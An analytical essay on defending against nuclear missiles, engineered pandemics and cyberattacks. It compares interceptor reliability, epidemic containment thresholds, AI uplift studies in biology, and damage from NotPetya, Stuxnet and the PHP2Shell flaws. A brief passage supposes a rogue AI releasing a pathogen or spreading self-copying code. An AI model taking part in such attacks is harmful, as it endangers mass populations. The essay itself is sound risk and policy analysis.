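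### Why one nuclear warhead is too many

The American Physical Society estimates that a single nuclear explosion over a large American city could kill a million people. Suppose 100 missiles approach and five get through. At the rate Armstrong calculated for Israel, about four people would die if the warheads were conventional. If they were nuclear and hit large cities, five million could die. A defense against nuclear missiles could let through only one in 25 million to keep the average toll at four.

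Intercontinental nuclear missiles are also harder to hit than the missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. Those flew at about 3 kilometers per second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7. The warhead spends most of its flight in space, where there is no air to slow lighter objects, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as the warhead. Defenders have to work out which object is real or shoot at all of them.

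The United States has one system in place to protect its territory from such missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, which cost about $70 million each and destroy a warhead by colliding with it. In 20 tests since 1999, they hit the target 11 times. The tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, none involved several missiles at once, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background.

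Because a single interceptor is unreliable, the operators would fire four or five at each object. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, as in the tests, and failures are independent, four have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.45^4) of stopping one warhead. Firing four at each of ten missiles with one warhead and no decoys would use 40 of the 44 interceptors and leave a 34 percent chance that at least one warhead would get through. If each missile also released three convincing decoys, the defenders would have about one interceptor per object, and their chance of stopping all ten warheads would fall to 0.55^10, or about one in 400.

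A central question in the dispute is whether North Korea could build decoys that good. The American Physical Society thinks it probably could, since the physics is well known, but North Korea has not demonstrated them in tests of long-range missiles. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. In 2020 an interceptor fired from a Navy ship destroyed a target with intercontinental range, under very favorable conditions. The American Physical Society still expects that, for about 15 years, missile defense will not reliably protect against anything beyond the simplest attacks.

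### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones. The project, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys.

A missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, and an interceptor in orbit has to be close by to hit it in that time. Because satellites keep moving, most of them are out of range at any moment. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping one liquid-fuel North Korean missile would take at least 400 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten launched together would take about 4,000. Solid-fuel missiles burn out faster, so stopping ten of those would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 to allow half a minute to decide whether to fire.

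The American Physical Society concluded that for each missile the attacker added, at about $20 million, the defender would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. Its estimate relied on old figures for space hardware and launches, and launches have become far cheaper since. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, therefore assumed a low launch price of $500 per kilogram. The low price made little difference, because launches account for less than 5 percent of the cost of the orbiting layer.

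CBO estimated that a system that would carry out the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, $743 billion of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage ten missiles at once. The interceptors would wear out after five years, so the United States would have to buy about 30,000 in all. This layer would cost about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. Even if an enemy missile with its warhead and silo cost $200 million, ten times the American Physical Society's figure, the defender would spend about $370 on this layer for every $1 the attacker spent. CBO warned that the whole system "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

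The Pentagon expects to spend $185 billion on Golden Dome over ten years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says CBO priced the wrong system. CBO's analysts acknowledge that they do not know what the Pentagon is building, because program officials have not briefed them. Guetlein may be right that his design is much cheaper than the one CBO priced, but it may also do much less.

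In September 2026 Guetlein announced that Golden Dome would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack," according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to link existing defenses for this purpose by 2028 and to add new technology, including lasers, by 2035. Contractors are to begin flight tests of the program's orbiting interceptors in 2027.

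Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. On November 19, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a Republican-led Senate committee wanted to cut most of the year's request. The program's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with funds already committed, according to *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

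### What a leaky defense can still do

Some supporters of missile defense dispute that it has to be nearly perfect, partly because a warhead can face several layers of defense. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of warheads, together they stop 99.2 percent. Out of 100 warheads, an average of 0.8 get through, compared with 20 for a single layer, but the chance that at least one arrives is still 55 percent. The layers are also not fully independent. The ship-based and ground-based interceptors both look for the warhead in space, so the same decoys could fool both.

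Shelters and dispersal reduce the harm from weapons that get through missile defenses. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, which is long enough for many people to reach a shelter if there were one nearby. The tunnels of Nagasaki showed how well a shelter can protect people. But shelters and dispersal don't save the city that survivors would need afterward.

Many supporters would settle for protection against small attacks, but these attacks are larger than they sound. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives likely sizes of five to ten warheads for one missile launched by accident, about 60 for a limited strike meant to coerce the United States, and about 100 for a Russian submarine acting without orders. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the defense would need a 98 to 99 percent chance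 of stopping each one in the accident, 99.8 percent in the coercive strike, and 99.9 percent in the submarine attack. The accidental launch is the most promising case, since nobody would have planned it to overwhelm the defense.

The best argument for an imperfect missile defense is that it makes an attacker doubt whether his plan will work. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* holds that missile defense deters attacks and gives leaders more time and options in a crisis. How much doubt it creates depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose he has ten warheads and the defense has an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each one. If he only needs to hit one city, no matter which, he has an 89 percent chance of succeeding. If he has to destroy five particular command posts at once and aims two warheads at each, his chance is 36 percent for each post and 0.36^5,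 or less than 1 percent, for all five.

Like a conqueror, an attacker who attempts decapitation needs several things to go right together. A modest defense could protect a government's ability to retaliate but not its cities, so the Pentagon's narrower aim makes more sense than the president's original one. Such a defense offers little against an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care where. It may also lead Russia and China to build more missiles, which would cancel some of the benefit.

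### What evidence would show that it works

The *Defense Dossier* (2025) from the AFPC, another Washington institute, contends that the United States can now build a comprehensive defense and only has to choose to. Tests could support this claim if interceptors repeatedly hit several long-range missiles at once, with realistic decoys and without the crews knowing the launch time. But to show with 95 percent confidence that a defense stops at least 99 percent of warheads, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. That would cost $60 to 90 billion at $200 to 300 million per test, and would take more than 350 years at the pace of testing since 1999.

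Making missile defense much cheaper would matter as much as improving its aim. If stopping one more missile cost less than building one, an attacker could no longer count on overwhelming the defense by adding missiles. Lasers might eventually make defense that cheap because they don't use up an interceptor with each shot, but David Mosher, CBO's director of national security analysis, says powerful lasers in space are not ready.

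The more favorable conclusion about conventional missiles could also change. Defenders in Israel and the Gulf kept deaths low during weeks of fighting, with help from the American stockpile of interceptors. If the interceptors ran out while the attacker still had missiles and launchers, people would have to rely on shelters and repair crews.

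## Whether societies can contain a deliberately released pathogen

A contagious pathogen is the hardest case for Clausewitz's theory, because nearly everything that weakened an invader either doesn't apply to a disease or helps it.

### An attack that grows as it advances

A pathogen multiplies in the people it infects and needs no supply line, whereas an invading army shrinks as it advances. Distance doesn't weaken the pathogen, so a patient 5,000 kilometers from the first case is just as contagious. Anthropic considers biological attacks especially worrying partly because the effects of a virus could spread far beyond the first target, unlike those of weapons that do local damage.

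Epidemiologists measure an outbreak's growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, ten cases lead to 30 new ones, those lead to 90, and the tenth round brings about 590,000 (10 × 3^10). If each round takes five days, ten rounds take about seven weeks.

The growth eventually ends because people who recover are usually immune for a while, so the disease runs out of people to infect. In that sense it has a culminating point. With an R of 3, new cases begin to fall once two-thirds of the population is immune. But in the simplest standard model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behavior, about 94 percent of people catch the disease before it dies out. Clausewitz's invader usually exhausted himself before he got what he came for, whereas an epidemic like this ends only after infecting nearly everyone, which is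 what an attacker who wants mass death is hoping for.

### How much transmission has to stop

If isolation, masks, vaccines and other measures block a share b of transmission, R falls to R × (1 − b). The epidemic shrinks when this is less than 1, so b has to be greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, the measures have to block more than two-thirds of transmission.

| Share of transmission blocked | R with the measures | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 10 |
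|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 590,000 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 577 |
| 60 percent | 1.2 | 62 |
| Two-thirds | 1 | 10 |
| 70 percent | 0.9 | 3 |
| 80 percent | 0.6 | fewer than 1 |

If a missile defense let through 30 percent of nuclear warheads, the result would be a disaster. But if each case of a disease would otherwise infect three people and a society blocks 70 percent of transmission, ten cases lead to about 90 more and then the disease dies out. Measures too weak to stop an epidemic can still shrink it greatly. Blocking half of transmission, for example, makes the tenth round of infections about a thousand times smaller.

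Weak measures can also combine into a strong defense. If three measures each independently block a third of transmission, together they leave (2/3)^3, or about 30 percent, of it, and R falls from 3 to 0.89. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for layers of interceptors, because people who refuse to wear a mask may also refuse to isolate.

Imperfect measures can contain an epidemic if they start early enough. Suppose a country's measures cut R, the average number of people each case infects, from 3 to 0.9. If they take effect after five rounds of transmission, when there are 2,430 new cases, about 22,000 more people will catch the disease. If they take effect after ten rounds, about 5.3 million more will.

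Defenses against transmission also have to work nearly everywhere. Suppose nine-tenths of a country's people block 80 percent of transmission, while the other tenth block none and mostly meet one another. The average is 72 percent, which is above the threshold for containment, yet cases keep tripling in the unprotected tenth and spreading to everyone else. A society in an epidemic therefore has to come close to guarding every point, which Clausewitz thought was the reverse of good defense.

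The share of transmission that must be blocked rises with R. Measles has an R of roughly 15 in a population without immunity, so stopping it means blocking about 93 percent. Defenders would have much less room for error against a pathogen that spread this easily.

### Lockdowns and vaccines against COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best evidence on whether a modern society can reach such a threshold. Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that R started at about 3.8 on average in eleven European countries and had fallen below 1 in all of them by early May. They credited lockdowns with cutting transmission by 81 percent, more than the 74 percent that an R of 3.8 requires. Transmission did fall far enough within weeks, but it is hard to be sure how much of the fall was due to lockdowns, because governments introduced several measures within days of one another and many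 people were already staying at home.

Keeping cases low was much harder. Most people were still not immune, so cases rose again when countries relaxed their rules, and few countries could keep schools and workplaces closed indefinitely. New Zealand managed better than most, helped by being surrounded by sea. It closed its borders, reported no active cases in June 2020, and kept infections rare until most adults had been able to get a vaccine.

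Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain became the first country to authorize a vaccine that had been through a large trial. Eleven months was remarkably fast for a vaccine, but it was long enough for 66 rounds of infection at five days each, so other measures had to hold the disease back in the meantime.

The G7 countries hope to have a vaccine within 100 days in the next pandemic. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doubts that this will be fast enough. He says scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, approving, making and distributing it take far longer. South African scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 11, 2021, and 100 days later it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those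 in Europe. Esvelt expects a deliberately released pathogen to spread even faster, and he points out that some diseases, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

Omicron is a somewhat unfair test because many governments were no longer trying very hard to stop the virus by then. But it does show that a vaccine produced on the G7's schedule could arrive too late for much of the population.

### Is the attacker's advantage permanent?

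In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues more generally that there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology. A pathogen spreads on its own, but defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. They rarely manage it, so he expects much of the damage to come before any response. He supports work on better defenses and thinks they might one day shift the balance, but for now he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

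Esvelt agrees with Amodei that medicine will probably be too slow, but he is far more hopeful about defense. He thinks nations could become "virtually immune" to pandemics with reliable early warning and good enough protective equipment for essential workers. The two disagree less than it seems, because Amodei's asymmetry between attack and defense comes from having to organize everything after the attack, and most of what Esvelt proposes would be in place beforehand.

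For early warning, Esvelt proposes that laboratories read all the genetic material in airport sewage every day and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. They wouldn't need to know which pathogen to look for or wait until patients fell ill, because a pathogen can't cause a pandemic without growing in this way. He estimates that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than a billion dollars a year, about the cost of 14 of the interceptors in Alaska. With an R of 3, a warning that comes one round of infection earlier leaves a third as many cases to deal with.

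A warning is useful only if people can act on it. Testing and contact tracing might contain a slow disease, but people often pass on influenza about two and a half days after catching it, which leaves tracers very little time. Esvelt therefore puts more weight on respirators. He calculates that just over 10 percent of Americans work in food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing. If they trusted their equipment enough to keep working, the country could get through even a very deadly pandemic without its basic services collapsing. In 2022 nobody made respirators that were both as protective and as comfortable as he wanted. They would also have to be stored close enough to reach people in time.

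Ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps reduce transmission even if nobody has noticed an outbreak and the public doesn't cooperate. They are probably the closest thing in an epidemic to Clausewitz's favorable ground, because the defender prepares them in advance and they work against many different pathogens. Esvelt particularly likes a type of ultraviolet light that kills viruses and bacteria but doesn't get through the outer layer of the skin or eyes. A small dose removes about 90 percent of the infectious particles in the air. When he wrote, regulators were still cautious about exposure because there had been few safety studies. Removing 90 percent of particles would reduce R by less than 90 percent, since people also infect one another at close range and in homes without such lamps.

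Clean air also has an economic advantage over missile defense, because it prevents colds and flu every winter, while an interceptor is useful only during an attack. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, so employers might have reason to buy air-cleaning systems even if they never think about bioterrorism.

Amodei's pessimism seems right about an unprepared society but less so about a prepared one. Europe got below the threshold in 2020 with almost no preparation, though at great cost. But most of Esvelt's defenses would have to be built and paid for on a scale no country has yet attempted, and a disease as contagious as measles might spread despite them.

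### Why earlier attackers failed

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death and had plenty of money and a virologist with graduate training, Seiichi Endo. He joined in 1987, started the cult's biological weapons program in 1990, and worked on it until his arrest in 1995. The program is not known to have killed anybody. The cult's best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used nerve gas and killed 14 people.

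Amodei notes that neither Aum nor other notorious attackers with scientific training used a contagious agent, and he thinks this was because they could not get or make one. He adds that people with the skill to cause an epidemic seldom have the motive, because they probably have a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose.

Esvelt's reading of Aum is more pessimistic. He thinks Endo's career strongly suggests that other people today may have the training, the resources and the wish to kill on a large scale. Both readings are reasonable, since a single well-known case in decades suggests that such people are rare but do exist. Esvelt also takes the Soviet Union's large biological weapons program as proof that governments may pursue such weapons against their own interests.

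These failures are evidence that biological weapons were difficult to make in the 1990s. They don't show whether societies could contain a contagious one, because Aum never set off an epidemic. Nearly everything known about containment comes from natural outbreaks, in which no enemy was trying to make things worse.

### When the disease comes back

Esvelt considers pandemic pathogens strategically useless to states, because they spread slowly by military standards and nobody can aim them. A government that started a pandemic would have to expect it to reach its own cities.

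This danger deters much as retaliation does, but without several of its problems. The victim doesn't have to identify the attacker, keep any weapons safe, or decide whether to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter the attack. An attacker who could hide from every investigator would still be exposed to the disease. In George's formula, p, the probability that the attacker suffers for the attack, would be close to 1 for any country with normal travel and trade.

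The risk that a pathogen will spread back to the attacker's own side restrains only attackers who care about that. Esvelt thinks powerful nations and rogue states can be deterred, and extremists who want to use a pathogen for blackmail can be deterred to some extent, but zealots who want mass death for its own sake cannot. By his very rough count, fewer than 25 governments might take an interest in pandemic pathogens, compared with more than a thousand extremists and more than a thousand zealots. A rogue AI would not be at risk of infection itself.

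Fear of infection may put off some would-be killers too. Amodei says the best objection to his worries is that people may not want to carry out a biological attack even if they could. An attack might infect the attacker, would take months of patience, and would give the attacker little control over who dies. But he considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives vary widely and one person willing to attack would be enough.

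Restraint can also fail if one side feels safe, like the country behind the walls in The Course Correct essay. The essay therefore expresses doubt that inventing more defensive technology will be enough, and argues that people worried about catastrophes pay too little attention to alliances and to institutions that can investigate and stop threats. Hardly any country could seal itself off so completely, but the example is a good reason to prefer defenses that many countries share over those that only one has.

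Amodei also fears that advances in biology might eventually allow attacks that harm some groups of people and spare others, which would weaken the restraint further. Esvelt answers that such a pattern of deaths would be obvious, and that this would still limit the weapon's usefulness to a powerful nation. The victims would probably know whom to blame, so ordinary retaliation might deter an attacker who no longer feared the disease.

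Denial is the only deterrent left against people who fear neither. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues propose a national framework that runs from prevention and detection to attribution, response and resilience. The title describes a form of deterrence by denial. Someone who hopes to kill millions has much less reason to spend months on an attack if he expects it to end after a hundred cases, though that expectation would not deter someone who would be satisfied with a hundred.

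### How much AI helps each side

Aum failed partly because it lacked skill, and Amodei worries that AI will provide that skill. An angry loner with an AI model could have the abilities of a trained virologist without the career and self-discipline that usually come with them.

The best experiment so far found little sign that AI helps beginners with laboratory work, though it used models from mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks that together resemble a virologist's work. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference of one person. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers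 estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei had written that Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested AI might double or triple the chance of success. The trial makes tripling look unlikely for beginners, but doubling is still within its plausible range.

AI helps beginners far more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting full use out of the models.

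Hands-on skill may not always be the barrier it was in the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models made several consequential mistakes. Models from 2026 no longer make them, so a new trial might well find a larger effect. On a test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61 percent, against 21.6 percent for human experts, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt helped to found. SecureBio's testers found no distinct improvement over earlier models, which already scored well above the experts.

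Test scores like these are still a poor guide to how likely an attack is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Answering a hard question is also different from running a research project. For *LabBench* (2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41 percent of the criteria. If that weakness lasts, it will slow down people developing treatments as well as attackers.

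Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* distinguishes the risk of chatbots, which spread competence to more people, from that of specialized biological design tools, which someone would need to create a dangerous new organism. AI agents are starting to make this distinction less clear.

Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, takes a position between those who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilization and those who think it adds nothing. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, says that current tools cannot invent a new virus from nothing and are on course to produce cures before harms. Kaelber therefore thinks it is most important to prepare to stop pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. Kaelber also doubts that slowing down or safeguarding the leading AI models would prevent biological attacks as well as it might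 prevent cyberattacks, because the most important design tools are not chatbots. This conflicts with Amodei's reliance on prevention, mostly because the two have different attackers in mind. Safeguards on a chatbot could stop a loner who needs to be taught everything, even if they did little to hinder an expert team with its own tools.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up attack much more than defense, because physical defenses improve more slowly than software. For example, if designing a vaccine already takes only a day, better AI can save at most that day, and most of the delay comes afterward. But making a weapon is physical work too, as the novices in the trial discovered, so it is unfair to compare the software side of attack with the physical side of defense.

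The stronger version of their argument is that an attacker needs one laboratory to succeed once, while a country the size of the United States would need respirators for more than 30 million essential workers. AI can't make up for a government's failure to buy them. But a good filter removes a virus from the air whether or not an AI helped design the virus, so a country that had prepared for natural pandemics would already have much of what it needed.

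## Whether cyberattacks can do lasting damage without holding anything

Malicious code can spread between computers much as a pathogen spreads between people, and it crosses oceans just as easily. But a company can erase an infected computer and reinstall everything on it, and doctors have no equivalent treatment for a patient. Attackers break into networks all the time, so the most important question is how long the damage lasts.

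### Ground that the defender builds

People built every part of a network, so it has no natural terrain like the hills and rivers that Clausewitz was confident would always help the defender. Its owner can change it overnight by closing a connection or replacing a program. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University points out in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that the owner can also inspect the whole system, while an intruder has a limited number of ways in.

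Few owners know their systems as well as this suggests. Most run software that someone else wrote, with flaws that neither the developer nor the owner has found. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors attackers, but there is no consensus.

Distance hardly protects a network, because a computer on another continent is about as easy to reach over the internet as one next door. In physical war, distance has always been an important barrier, and the political scientist Erik Gartzke notes in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that sharing a border is still the best single predictor of conflict between two states.

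An attacker who can reach a network still has to get in, learn how the system works and stay unnoticed until he is ready to wreck it. When hackers brought down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023, Ukrainian investigators concluded that they had been inside its network since at least May. So this kind of attacker does have to hold something, his access to the network, but before the attack instead of afterward. He can also lose that access without a fight, because a routine update may close his way in. A missile has no such weakness, since it works just as well after routine changes in the target city.

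Sophisticated cyberattacks also take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, according to an estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS considers this a large part of why cyberattacks have played a fairly modest role in Ukraine since 2022, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. It warns that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck.

### Gartzke's delay bombs

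A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid or an airport may be tremendously costly, but Gartzke expects people to repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply. He argues that the attack gives only a temporary advantage, which is worth little unless the attacker uses it to do something permanent, usually with ordinary military force.

Gartzke illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. The real raid sank ships, and Japan hoped to use the time this gave it to seize oil fields and fortify its gains. Gartzke imagines that the Japanese planes had instead carried "delay bombs" that merely disabled each ship for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Such a raid would have brought the United States into the war without slowing its response much, so Japan would almost certainly have preferred not to attack. He thinks cyberattacks are like delay bombs and therefore help strong states more than weak ones, because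 strong states can follow them up with force.

Cyberattacks also make poor threats. A government that proves it can shut down an enemy's phone network helps the enemy find and fix the weakness. Gartzke calls cyber weapons "use and lose" capabilities and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which remained frightening after the United States revealed them because other countries were slow to find a way to counter them.

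Much of this argument assumes that the attacker has a political aim. Gartzke thinks most people are safe because nobody would gain from hurting them, and he concedes in a footnote that aggression would become endemic if harming people were rewarding in itself. An attacker who wants a blackout for its own sake doesn't need troops to exploit it.

The claim that cyberattacks do only temporary damage doesn't depend on the attacker's motives. If it is right, an attacker who wants destruction has to keep coming back, like the bombers that returned to Leuna 22 times. Repeating a cyberattack may be harder than repeating a bombing raid, because each cyberattack may show the defender which flaw to repair, while the same type of bomb works just as well the second time.

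Lucas Kello, another political scientist, thinks that analyzing cyberattacks through Clausewitz's theory of war misses the main danger. *Correspondence*, a later exchange on the subject, quotes his view that the "virtual weapon" widens the range of possible harms between war and peace. That is a good reason to worry about attacks that would never count as war, but it doesn't show that their effects last.

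### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance can be assessed only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. For each side, Slayton subtracts the operation's cost from its value, then compares the results. Skilled people account for most of the cost, so a well-run organization can make attacks on itself more expensive.

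Slayton applies this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The attackers, whom Slayton identifies as the United States and Israel, probably spent far more than Iran did, and they set back its nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the money went to gathering intelligence. To damage a machine in a particular way, an attacker has to understand the machine as well as the computer that controls it, and engineers often pass on that knowledge without writing it down.

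The governments involved kept their budgets secret, so the comparison is an estimate. It also doesn't show that the operation wasted money, because both sides thought Iran's nuclear program was worth much more than either spent.

Stuxnet may be a poor guide to destructive attacks because its makers wanted to damage certain machines without anyone noticing. An attacker who wants to break as much as possible has a simpler goal, and Slayton attributes the apparent advantage of offense in cyberspace to attackers' relatively simple goals and defenders' poor management.

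### NotPetya and the war in Ukraine

NotPetya is probably the most expensive cyberattack on record. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. The attack began in Ukraine on June 27, 2017, and spread around the world within hours. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The program demanded a ransom, but paying it did not bring the data back.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost nearly its whole computer network to NotPetya. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while others kept cargo moving with improvised methods. The attack cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million. NotPetya also wiped almost every copy of the records the network used to identify its users, but by luck a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, and the copy there survived.

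NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. Like a disease, self-copying code can spread back to whoever released it, which would matter to any attacker that depends on computers, as an AI would.

Later attacks on Ukraine were narrower, and recovery again took days or weeks. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The operator, Viasat, had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. The attack on Kyivstar cut off some 24 million mobile customers and wiped thousands of virtual servers, but the company restored all its services in eight days. In December 2015, hackers had cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. Russian missiles have done much longer-lasting harm to the same grid because they destroy equipment that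 crews must replace.

These cases support Gartzke's claim that cyber damage is temporary, but help was available each time. Ukraine had years of practice and plenty of foreign assistance, and Maersk could buy new computers from suppliers that were still in business. If 100 specialist teams each need ten days to rebuild a company, they can restore 100 companies in ten days, but 10,000 would take them almost three years. In practice, the teams would start with hospitals and power companies, and many firms would manage on their own, but repair would still be much slower when everyone needs it at once.

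### A race to find the same flaws

Repair also matters before an attack, because many attacks rely on a zero-day, a software flaw that the developers and users don't know about. If defenders find the flaw first, they can fix it. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model this race in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*.

Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random and without regard to the other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Since the defender misses a share 1 − D/N, the attacker ends up with an average of

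A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D is larger than N. The middle column of the table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The right-hand column shows how many flaws the attacker would have to find to expect one that he can use.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one usable one |
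|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

When each side finds only ten flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nine of the attacker's ten are still usable. At first, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more usable flaws. Once each side has found half of all the flaws, the overlap begins to grow faster than the attacker's collection, so his supply of usable flaws shrinks, reaching zero if the defender finds them all.

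Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one doesn't. Clausewitz thought that guarding all points was the opposite of good defense, but it makes sense for a defender who can cover them.

A software fix, once written, can protect every copy of the program, but a missile defense has to stop each missile separately. If a ship fires two interceptors at every missile and each has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, 4 percent of the missiles get through on average. That is four missiles out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack.

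The defender's eventual advantage is smaller against an attacker who needs only one flaw. When each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one the defender missed. An attacker who needs four flaws at once, as many as Stuxnet used in Windows, can no longer succeed once the defender has found 97. Defenders can therefore gain a great deal by building systems in which a single flaw isn't enough for an attack.

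Real searches for software flaws are not random, and developers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them, which would help the defender. If the tools let defenders find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones, defenders would have a decisive advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation could help either side in the short run.

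### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

AI has greatly increased the amount of searching for flaws, and companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model at the time to organizations responsible for critical software instead of releasing it broadly, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026). In the model above, a head start helps defenders a lot. If the defender has found 50 flaws and the attacker only ten, the attacker has five usable ones instead of 25.

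beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." Some signatories had a commercial interest in the warning because they sell AI models or security products, but events soon gave it some support.

In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The PHP team released emergency fixes on October 21, but by then word had leaked, and many sites went offline as a precaution (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fixes, and mass attempts began soon after the fixes were released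 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws mostly seem to have failed at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses on one laboratory's monitoring systems by October 26. Attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, which were deliberately easy targets, but nobody had reported widespread break-ins. One security firm withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

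This outcome was better than many had feared, but it doesn't show the flaws were harmless. The security company Trail of Bits had built a working attack that its chief executive said succeeded against ordinary servers, and kept the details private. Ferreira (2026) wrote on November 4 in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new exploit was ravaging servers. A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

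The precautions themselves also caused disruption. Japan's banks went offline even though Japanese officials had not seen a single successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). An attacker who only wants disruption may get a day of it by making a threat look serious.

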